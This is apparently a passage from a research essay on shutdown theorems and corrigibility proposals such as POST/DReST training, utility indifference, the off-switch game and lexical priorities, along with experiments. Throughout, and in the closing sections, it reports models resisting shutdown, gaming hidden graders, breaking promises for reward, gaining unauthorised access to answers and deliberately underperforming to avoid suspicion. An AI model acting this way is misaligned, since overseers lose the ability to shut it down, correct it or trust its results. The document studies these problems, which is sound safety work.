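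Hand-written rewards have often failed this test. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top when the agent let go, so it turned the brick on its end.

Thorstad replies that these were simple systems with crude rewards, and that language models understand instructions much better. He told GPT-4o, which he admits was far from the best model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad uses the term "wise fool problem" for the opposite assumption, in which theorists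 imagine agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so.

The cancer example is good evidence of understanding, and it makes the crudest misreadings less likely. It is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it could act and seeking power would help it finish its task. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects a superintelligence to lack the motivation must argue for it. Developers who plan to rely on learned values likewise need evidence that the values a model can describe are the ones that guide its choices, including in cases its training left undetermined.

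## The assumption of one known, fixed and complete ranking of outcomes

In every count so far, the agent has had a single goal, however the goals were restricted or weighted. Using a single reward function R assumes that any two outcomes can be compared by the numbers R gives them, that the agent knows those numbers, and that nothing people do changes them. Lines 1 and 4 of the swap proof rely on all three assumptions.

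Other arguments for instrumental convergence also depend on this assumption. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that when an agent regards its goal as settled, people's power to override it reduces, for most goals, how fully it can expect to achieve that goal. He notes that his argument does not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences, and that an agent unsure of its goal may prefer to let people override it.

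### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may have no preference between them. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 a year in the law job would make her prefer it. Usually it wouldn't, and decision theorists call this a preferential gap. Preferences with such gaps are incomplete. No single list of numbers can represent them, because the law job would have to equal the music job both with and without the extra £100, even though she prefers the law job with it.

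Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training AI agents to have gaps of this kind about when people shut them down. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it

1. has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length;
2. lacks a preference between every pair of trajectories of different lengths.

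In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

In the three-outcome example, shutdown comes after one step and each fruit after two. A POST agent that goes right picks the better fruit, but it has no preference between shutdown and either fruit, so it chooses its direction at random. If it goes each way with probability one-half, it favours neither survival nor shutdown in any of the six arrangements. The swap proof fails at line 1 because the agent ranks short and long trajectories separately, so V(a; R) and V(a′; R) are not on a common scale. Swapping shutdown's 10 with the cherry's 5 does not affect the agent's choice of direction.

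Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not require complete preferences, since it also covers procedures with no preferences at all. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) is therefore not quite right to include it when claiming that the shutdown theorems all require complete preferences. A POST agent meets the theorem's conditions trivially, because no arrangement makes it favour shutdown, but the theorem then implies only that at least zero arrangements make it favour survival.

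### From having no preference to not paying

An agent that resisted shutdown half the time would not be safe. Thornley and colleagues reply that a deployed agent always chooses between lotteries rather than guaranteed trajectories, because a competent agent assigns some probability to every possible shutdown time, whatever it does. Resisting might mean a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at step 1 and a 99 per cent chance at step 2, while allowing shutdown might reverse those figures. Both lotteries contain the same two trajectory lengths, so a POST agent can prefer one to the other.

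Thornley and colleagues prove in three steps that it will always prefer to allow shutdown. Each step needs further conditions.

| What follows | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths | It prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Its preferences never run in a circle. If it has any preferences between lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, it prefers a lottery that is better in nearly every situation and worse in none |
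| Neutrality: the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths | If it lacks a preference between some lotteries, it will not pay to make one of them more likely |
| The agent never resists shutdown | Resisting always uses up something that the agent could have spent on its goals. The agent never picks an option if it prefers another that is available |

In the paper's example illustrating the condition about circles, an agent makes money for its user, chance picks one of three equally likely situations, and shutdown comes early or late.

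| Lottery | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, early | $3, early | $3, early |
| B | $2, early | $2, early | $5, late |
| C | $1, early | $4, late | $4, late |
| D | $3, late | $3, late | $3, late |
| E | $5, early | $2, late | $2, late |
| F | $4, early | $4, early | $1, late |

Lottery A is better than lottery B in two of the three situations. In the third, their outcomes differ in length, so the agent has no preference between those outcomes. The same is true of B and C, and so on through F and A. If being better in two situations out of three were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer each lottery to the next and the last to the first. To avoid this cycle, it must not form preferences on that basis. With more situations, the argument also applies to lotteries that are better in nearly all of them.

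For the second step, Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates the condition to a customer who lets a wheel choose her ice cream and then pays to bias the wheel towards one flavour. She could have chosen that flavour for free at the start. They expect training to remove such waste from capable agents.

A test question from the later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* illustrates Neutrality. An AI system is writing a speech that will be scored out of 10. It can spend time making an early shutdown less likely, but the speech will then be worse.

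| Option | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 4 | 9 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Pay to change them | 3 | 8 | 30% | 6.5 |

A system that maximises its expected score pays. A neutral system does not, because paying costs it a point whenever shutdown comes.

Cullen and colleagues also describe a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up its scores for each length and ignores how likely each length is. Leaving the chances alone is worth 13 and paying to change them is worth 11. Such an agent behaves roughly like an ordinary maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes. It can still make investments, since it would accept a speech worth 3.5 after an early shutdown in return for one worth 10 after a late one.

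The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that resisting shutdown always wastes something. Suppose an agent can move to a faster computer that its operators cannot reach. The move blocks shutdown and improves the agent's work however long it runs, so a neutral agent makes the move unless it can find an equally fast computer within the operators' reach. Neutrality also doesn't limit what the agent takes from other people. An agent that doesn't care when it is shut down can still gain from extra resources before then, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about taking resources could still apply to it.

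### The DReST reward

An ordinary reward teaches an agent to prefer whichever length allows it to do more. Thornley and colleagues instead use Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small environment many times, collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each play is a mini-episode. In mini-episode i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

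Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The divisor m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect at this length, and dividing by it makes the best result at every length worth the same.

If λ = 0.9, there are two possible lengths, and the agent has chosen the long trajectory ten times in a row, the best long result now earns 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and the best short result earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. The agent does not remember its earlier choices, so it cannot take turns and can only settle on a probability of choosing each length. Over 64 mini-episodes, an agent that always takes the best long trajectory earns about 19 in total, while one that chooses the best long or the best short trajectory with equal probability earns about 67 on average. Thornley and colleagues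 prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses all the available lengths equally often and collects as much as it can at each.

The measure of the first property is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, this runs from 0 bits (always the same length) to 1 bit (an even split). The measure of usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

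### Gridworlds and language models

In Thornley and colleagues' main test, a mini-episode ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in the short version and 3 in the long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward, each for 131,072 mini-episodes, using a simple algorithm with no neural network. The ordinary agents learned to press the button nearly every time, and the DReST agents about half the time. Both groups learned to collect coins at about the same speed. DReST agents in eight other gridworlds also scored close to the maximum on both measures.

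Developers of a real system would rarely know m exactly. When the researchers left out the division by m, the entropy stayed above 0.5 bits even where one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. An 89–11 split has an entropy of 0.5 bits, so a result above that level can still be far from neutral.

Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural networks trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C. They trained the agents on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others.

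| Training | Entropy of length (bits) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The DReST agents did better than the ordinary agents on the new gridworlds, although they had done worse on the training set. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helps to prevent overfitting. However, this measure of usefulness leaves out some of the reward lost by choosing at random. If the short trajectory offers a coin worth 2 and the long one a coin worth 4, an agent that chooses between them with equal probability scores a perfect 1.0 but collects 3 on average, whereas an ordinary agent collects 4.

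The later version of the study fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts. Each prompt offered a better and a worse result at a shorter and a longer length. On new tasks, the average probability of choosing the longer length fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama, and both models almost always chose the better result.

The researchers then gave the models 500 questions like the one about the speech, which involve lotteries and so differ from the training prompts.

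| Model | Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | Share of questions where paying is the likelier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Llama before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

These results support the step from POST to Neutrality, since random choice alone would have moved the probabilities towards one-half. But the theory predicts that a neutral agent never accepts a loss to influence shutdown. A model that did so with an independent probability of 0.30 in each of ten decisions would accept at least one loss in 97 per cent of cases. A model that always took its most likely option would do much better. Llama also learned a broader reluctance to influence shutdown than intended, which applied even when doing so involved no loss or improved its work.

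All of these are multiple-choice questions. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) instead inserted shutdown requests into the records of agents at work, and found that models without this training resisted at rates of up to 11.7 per cent. Nobody has yet reported how DReST models behave in such a test.

### Money pumps and commitments

A traditional objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers the cherry to the apple and has a preferential gap between each fruit and shutdown. It starts with a cherry ticket and swaps it for a shutdown ticket, since it has no preference against doing so. For the same reason, it then swaps the shutdown ticket for an apple ticket, which is worse by its own preferences than the cherry ticket it started with.

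Thornley replied in 2023 that the agent can avoid this loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It would refuse the apple after giving up the cherry. Sami Petersen developed a formal rule of this kind in the same year. Under the rule, the agent must remember what it turned down, but it doesn't have to rank the fruits against shutdown.

John Wentworth and David Lorell raised a harder problem in 2023. An agent with gaps in its ranking may have a reason to close them. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face a choice between the apple and shutdown or a choice between shutdown and the cherry. It can choose at random when the time comes, or it can commit now to taking shutdown over the apple and the cherry over shutdown.

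| Plan | Apple | Shutdown | Cherry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Commit in advance | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Shutdown is equally likely under both plans, but the commitment replaces the apple with the cherry. Once committed, the agent acts as if it ranked the cherry above shutdown and shutdown above the apple, which is a complete ranking. It will then avoid shutdown whenever the cherry is available. Neutrality, applied to whole plans, favours the commitment, because a guaranteed cherry after the longer trajectory is better than an even chance of either fruit.

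One reply is that the agent gains only if it binds itself before it learns which choice it faces, so an agent that decides afresh at each step has no reason to rank the cherry above shutdown. Another is that DReST penalises the commitment during training, because the agent plays the same environment repeatedly and receives less reward if it always chooses the same length. But after training, a capable agent might see the advantage of committing itself, and planning ahead is much of what makes an agent useful. This possibility seems a more serious threat to the proposal than the money pump.

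How an agent plans over time matters for agents with complete preferences too. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an earlier theorem by Thornley about when agents try to control their shutdown button assumes that they choose by backward induction, working out their last choice first.

The gap will survive further training only if that training doesn't reward one trajectory length over another. Ordinary training rewards longer trajectories whenever more time allows better work, as it did for the gridworld agents given ordinary rewards. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* suggests that companies apply DReST in the environments they already use, after giving agents plain ways to stop or to request more time. Thornley expects this to be easier than training good values, because the condition is simple and developers can easily observe a trajectory's length, but the question remains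 open.

The definition of trajectory length must also cover successors. If an agent starts a copy of itself before shutdown, the copy does not lengthen the agent's own trajectory, so POST allows the agent to prefer starting it. Designers could close this gap by counting the copy's running time toward the length, but only for copies they can find.

### Agents that do not know their goal

An agent might have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. By itself, this uncertainty makes survival more attractive. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) studies a game in which a person tells an AI system its objective only after the system has begun to act. The system does best by maximising its average performance over the objectives it might receive.

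Suppose the player in the three-outcome example considers all six arrangements equally likely and will find out at the junction which one is true. Going right is then worth about 8.3 on average and going left is worth 5, the same as the POWER figures in the first section. The player therefore goes right in all six arrangements, including the two in which shutdown is best.

The uncertainty helps only if somebody who knows the goal can speak up in time. If an operator asks for shutdown exactly when shutdown is best, a player who obeys gets 10 in every arrangement, which is more than 8.3.

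Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed this incentive in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The action is worth U to the person, and the robot does not know U. Being off is worth 0. If the person knows U and decides correctly, then

value of acting = E[U]

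value of switching off = 0

value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)]

Since max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, if U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, acting is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and deferring is worth 7.

### When people make mistakes or the robot is wrong

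Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. Let G be the action's expected gains, here 0.7 × 10 = 7, and L its expected losses, here 0.3 × 20 = 6. Acting is still worth G − L. Deferring is worth G(1 − e) − Le, because a mistake either blocks a good action or allows a bad one. Deferring is therefore better than acting when

e < L / (G + L)

| Probability that U is 10 | Acting | Deferring, if the person is never wrong | Error rate below which deferring is better |
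|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | none |

As a robot learns more about what people want, it becomes more confident and tolerates less human error. In the three-outcome example, the uncertain player should obey as long as the operator is wrong less than a quarter of the time, but a player who already knows the arrangement gains nothing by obeying.

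The robot's confidence may also be mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the range of reward functions a system considers can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the action is worth −20, but the designers left out the feature that makes it harmful, so the robot gives U = −20 a probability of zero. When a perfectly rational person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the person is making a mistake, and it ignores the command. Carey recommended looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small module, which developers can verify, works correctly.

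An uncertain agent can still make the comparison in line 1 of the swap proof by comparing averages. The proof fails at line 4, which swaps the agent's rewards while keeping its options the same. In the off-switch game, the operator's decision depends on those rewards, so swapping the utilities of shutdown and the cherry also changes what he asks for. The agent is therefore not guaranteed to earn under φR what its copy earned under R.

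The assumption stays broken under further training only if the system continues to assign a realistic probability to being wrong about its goal and to treat people's commands as evidence about its mistake. Clark points out that an agent that is certain of its goal may still value people's ability to correct its errors in pursuing it. This reason for accepting correction also weakens as the agent comes to trust its own competence more than its operators'.

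### Making shutdown worth the same

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, in *Corrigibility* (2015), examined a way to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button, building on earlier work by Armstrong. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and a shutdown utility function, U_S:

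utility = U_N if nobody presses the button

utility = U_S + θ if somebody presses it

θ = E[U_N, given no press] − E[U_S, given a press]

The correction θ gives the agent the same expected utility with a press as without one, so its expected utility is E[U_N, given no press], however likely a press is.

Suppose the better fruit is worth 10, shutdown is worth 5, and the operator will press the button with probability one-half. Blocking the button reduces the agent's payoff by 1. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 7.5 and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent blocks it. With the correction, leaving it alone is worth 10 and blocking it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

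Line 1 of the swap proof is the assumption that one side is strictly better. If the designers recalculate θ for each goal, shutdown is always worth as much as the better fruit, so all six arrangements are ties. Swapping shutdown's utility with the cherry's no longer matters, because the new θ cancels the difference.

But a tie is fragile. The indifferent agent has no reason to repair a broken button or make sure its successors have one, and it will leave the button out to save even a small amount of resources. It also plans as if nobody will press the button, so it doesn't prepare for an orderly shutdown.

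Another problem is that θ uses averages that are conditional on a press. Suppose the fruit will be worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent can rig the button to go down whenever the fruit is worth 0. Given no press, the fruit is then certain to be worth 10, so the agent's expected utility rises from 5 to 10. Decision theorists call this managing the news. Designers can avoid it by calculating θ from what would have happened if the button had been disconnected, but the agent then needs a reliable model of events that never occur.

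Koen Holtman developed the idea further in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020). He designed a safety layer for a utility-maximising agent and proved that it works as intended in a large class of "non-hostile" worlds. His agents have an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which addresses some of the concern about self-modification. In a hostile world, an outside force might still be strong enough to break the layer.

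Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proposed in 2016 to change the learning algorithm instead, so that being interrupted by people does not teach an agent to avoid interruption. Q-learning already works this way because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next, whether or not somebody interrupted it. Thornley and colleagues cite a 2017 gridworld test in which Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C learned to resist it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that the treatment of interruptions matters only during training. After that, the question is whether the finished policy avoids shutdown, and an agent that can plan might do so without having learned it from an interruption.

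### One utility function and many corrections

People may want to correct the agent by giving it a different goal, as well as by shutting it down. Alexander Turner argued in 2021 that one formal version of corrigibility does not fit any single utility function. The three-outcome example can show the difficulty if the operator may ask for either fruit and the designers want the agent to strictly prefer the one he asks for. The cherry must then have more utility than the apple when he asks for the cherry, and less when he asks for the apple. No fixed list of utilities for the outcomes can meet both requirements.

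A utility function over whole histories can reward obedience. It might assign 10 to "cherry after a request for the cherry", 9 to "apple after a request for the apple" and 0 to ignoring a request. This agent obeys, but it would rather receive the first request than the second, so it has a reason to influence the operator. Setting both values to exactly 10 removes that reason, but it brings back a tie between the two requests, which is as fragile as the tie in utility indifference.

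### Goals in strict order of priority

Aran Nayebi proposed an alternative to ties in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). His agent has five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to people's commands;
2. preserving their access to the off switch;
3. telling the truth;
4. having little impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation;
5. doing its task.

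A lower score matters only when the higher ones are equal. In the three-outcome example, an agent that gives first priority to obeying shutdown requests goes left in all six arrangements if the operator requests shutdown, and in two of the six if he doesn't. The first score alone would leave the agent free to prevent the request, so the second and third are meant to stop it from disabling the switch or deceiving the operator.

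Nayebi enforces the order with large gaps between weights. If each score runs from 0 to 1 and the weights are 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1, ignoring a command lowers the total by 10,000, while the other four scores together can add at most 1,111. With weights like these, the agent again has a single, complete and fixed ranking, so lines 1 and 4 of the swap proof still apply to it. The proof fails at line 3, because designers would never swap the value of obeying with the value of a cherry. Priorities therefore work like a rubric in which compliance outweighs everything else.

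Nayebi proves that his agent is corrigible in a one-round off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, he proves only that the probability of violating a safety property stays below a known limit if the agent learns each score with a small error and plans almost optimally.

If the agent learned the first score so badly that obeying and ignoring a command differed by only 0.1, disobedience would lower the total by only 1,000 in the example above, and the other scores could outweigh that. Later training on the task alone could narrow the gap in the same way, so developers would have to check the priorities again after every round of training. An agent that modifies itself has a reason to keep the priorities as long as its current scores take into account what its modified version will do.

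Tampering by outsiders is harder to rule out. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. A procedure can certify the agent's corrigibility over a fixed number of steps in a reasonable time, but not beyond those steps.

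## The assumption that a trained agent pursues its reward

Developers train a language model by using a reward to adjust its weights, rather than by writing in a goal. They then have to infer from the agent's behaviour what goal it has learned, if any. The swap proof does not cover the step from reward to learned goal. Tarsney points out that the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards, or one that its developers trained to do so. Going from "most reward functions make survival optimal" to "most trained agents will try to survive" therefore requires the further premise that training on a reward produces an agent that pursues that reward.

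### Reward as a training signal

Alexander Turner, who had proved many of the theorems, rejected this assumption in 2022. His argument concerned policy-gradient methods, a common way to train neural networks by reinforcement learning. In these methods, the reward sets how strongly an update strengthens the computations that led to an action. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen the link between seeing rubbish and picking it up. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, no update has strengthened plans to press it. A robot that wants a clean room also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about buttons instead of rubbish.

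Turner disputed the claim that selecting for high reward must produce agents that want reward. His counterexample was evolution, which selected for the spread of genes but produced people who mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, training favours agents that head for red objects as strongly as agents that head for the goal.

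The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is clearly true of some, such as BoMAI, the boxed agent described earlier, which plans to maximise its reward because its designers wrote that objective into the algorithm. Turner accepted that such agents are possible but did not expect trained networks to resemble them.

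He had earlier defended the study of optimal policies by arguing that training methods aim at them. Developers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, he said, and anyone who thinks a design is safe in practice but unsafe at the optimum should be able to explain why. A critic replied that the proofs cover simple algorithms that store a separate entry for each state, and that almost none hold for neural networks. The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot. The critic added that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would require infinite computing power.

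Turner later wrote that the critic was right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. He came to think that the theorems are informative about an agent's internal utility function over the plans it considers, not about optimal policies for a reward. On this reading, R is the robot's learned preference for a clean room, and the states are outcomes it can represent. If the robot plans competently and knows that being switched off would end the cleaning, line 1 of the swap proof applies to it.

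The argument from optimality still has some force because developers keep training while performance improves. But agents with many different goals could score highly on the training tasks, and those goals can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An agent could also score highly through habits, without having a goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an agent can respond to instrumental incentives without being a coherent maximiser, because training keeps useful habits, and gaining control may be one of them. This is plausible in situations that resemble training, but habits become less useful as situations differ more from it.

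### A theorem about learned goals

To apply the swap proof to learned goals, we need a reason to think the agent could just as easily have learned the swapped goal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) offers one. It starts from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that received correct feedback throughout training competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

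The game CoinRun, for example, rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent that wanted the coin would behave the same as one that wanted to reach the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The argument goes as follows.

1. Divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not.
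2. Collect every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the visited states is optimal. This is the training-compatible goal set. For CoinRun, it includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".
3. Assume that the agent learns one member of this set, and that each member is equally likely.
4. Put the agent in a new state, where one action certainly leads to shutdown and the other actions lead only to states it never visited in training.
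5. Take any goal in the set that favours shutdown, and swap the reward of shutdown with that of a recurrent state, meaning a state to which the agent can keep returning. Training never involved either state, so the swapped goal is in the set too.
6. The swapped goal favours survival. With n suitable recurrent states there are n different partners for each goal that favours shutdown, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies.

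The conclusion is that at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown, leaving ties aside.

Step 6 depends on a short calculation. Let r be the reward for shutdown, which the agent collects only once, and let c be the reward for the recurrent state. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state, where a visit at the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. If shutdown is strictly better before the swap, then

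before the swap: r > c × V, and so r > c when V > 1

after the swap: r × V > r > c

so the recurrent state is now the better choice. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and a patient enough agent therefore has V > 1 for every recurrent state it can reach. Rewards must not be negative, because a penalty on the way to the recurrent state could cancel the gain.

In the three-outcome example, suppose the agent trained in other mazes and has never seen the fork, shutdown or either fruit. All six arrangements are then compatible with its training. An agent that goes right reaches a fruit at the second step and stays there, so V = γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above 0.5. With two fruits, the theorem guarantees that at least two-thirds of the arrangements favour survival. At γ = 0.6, exactly four of the six do. When γ is above 2/3, all six do, because collecting 5 repeatedly is worth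 more than collecting 10 once.

The claim in step 5 holds only if the agent cannot reach the unvisited states during training, or if the definition ignores rewards outside the training data. Krakovna and Kramar do not list this condition. If the agent could have walked from a training state to an unvisited one, moving a reward of 10 to the unvisited state might make that walk the best action, and what the agent did in training would no longer be optimal.

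### Which assumptions fit language models

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and ask for work on how likely those assumptions are to hold. Some are much more doubtful than others for language models trained on broad data.

| Assumption | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal that a reward function can express | Uncertain, since a model may learn habits or take a new goal from each prompt |
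| Every compatible goal is equally likely | Poorly, since training favours goals that treat similar situations alike |
| Rewards are non-negative | Uncertain, since developers often subtract points for bad behaviour |
| The discount rate is high | Probably well enough for agents trained on long tasks, though nobody can read a discount rate off a network |
| No training state is reachable from the new one | It depends on what counts as a state |
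| There are finitely many states and actions | Well enough |

The difficulty with the fifth row is that the theorem needs a description of states coarse enough for states to repeat but fine enough for the shutdown situation to be unlike anything in training. If a state is the full text of a conversation, nearly every conversation after training is new, and none leads back to one from training. But a growing conversation never returns to an earlier state, so there is no recurrent state whose reward could be swapped with shutdown's. If a state is a summary, such as "the user has asked the agent to stop", states do recur, but broad training data will then include many of them, and the shutdown situation is no longer new.

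In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad mainly criticizes the equal weighting. He extends the point he made with the old lady to situations that training never covered. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably walk away, however many ways there are to misuse it, because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Under the equal weighting, each new option would make walking away less likely.

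If the equal weighting were right, an agent would learn little from experience, as the three-outcome example can show. Suppose the agent maximises the utility of its final outcome and has already faced some of the choices in training.

| What the agent did in training | Compatible arrangements | Those that favour survival |
|---|---|---|
| It never met any of the three outcomes | 6 | 4 |
| It chose shutdown over the cherry | 3 | 1 |
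| It chose the cherry over shutdown | 3 | 3 |
| It chose shutdown over both fruits | 2 | 0 |

If the agent chose shutdown over k fruits in training and then meets n unfamiliar ones, shutdown is still the best outcome in (k + 1)/(n + k + 1) of the compatible arrangements. An agent that had chosen shutdown over 99 kinds of fruit would therefore have only an even chance of choosing it over 100 new kinds, which nobody would expect of a language model or a child.

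Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against the figure n/(n + 1), but it does not show that models extend their training in the intended way. The CoinRun agent also generalised from its training to new levels, where it consistently went to the end of the level instead of the coin. In another experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. An agent rewarded for harvesting trees in dense forest learned to chop as fast as possible, which caused deforestation in other environments.

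Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that fewer misreadings remain possible as systems learn from more environments. GPT-4o rejected the idea of hoarding keys when he suggested it. Learning from more environments probably does rule out misreadings that anyone can describe as mistakes. It is harder to rule out a goal that earns full reward in every environment the developers add.

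### Learning what the grader wants

A model's grader is the process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' intentions behave alike.

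To tell them apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. Each set gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference from the grader's. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

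| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the model believes the grader rewards finishing | If it believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's average sensitivity to the grader also rose during training, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. In a second model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

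This result bears on the theorems more directly than most, although it does not involve shutdown. When the experiment changes one parameter, the model's belief about the grader, the model's choice changes too. That is close to what Turner and Tadepalli mean by retargetability. The result also suggests that the learned goal is far from a random draw. A reward-seeking agent at the fork would accept shutdown if it expected the grader to reward that, and would go for the fruit if it expected a reward for fruit. If it thought no grader was watching, its past good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do.

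The finding also complicates Turner's argument. He has since distinguished an agent that values the reward signal itself from one that finds unintended ways to score well, and says that most observed cheating is of the second kind. But he now considers the first kind more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so updates can strengthen plans that refer to it. The o3 experiment cannot show which kind it found because, as Højmark and colleagues note, their measure does not separate a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim.

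Two recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe similar behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, early training snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and tailored their output to it. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In a hand-picked example from the o3 run, a model added an unrelated string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden grading file checked for it. In these cases, models went beyond their instructions in connection with a score. This is poor evidence of a desire to survive, but reasonable evidence that pursuing a task can produce intermediate aims nobody asked for.

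### Tests of resistance to shutdown

The best-known experiments on shutdown come from Palisade Research. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, calling a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message told the model that the next call would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

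How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the prompt. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that shutdown should happen even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

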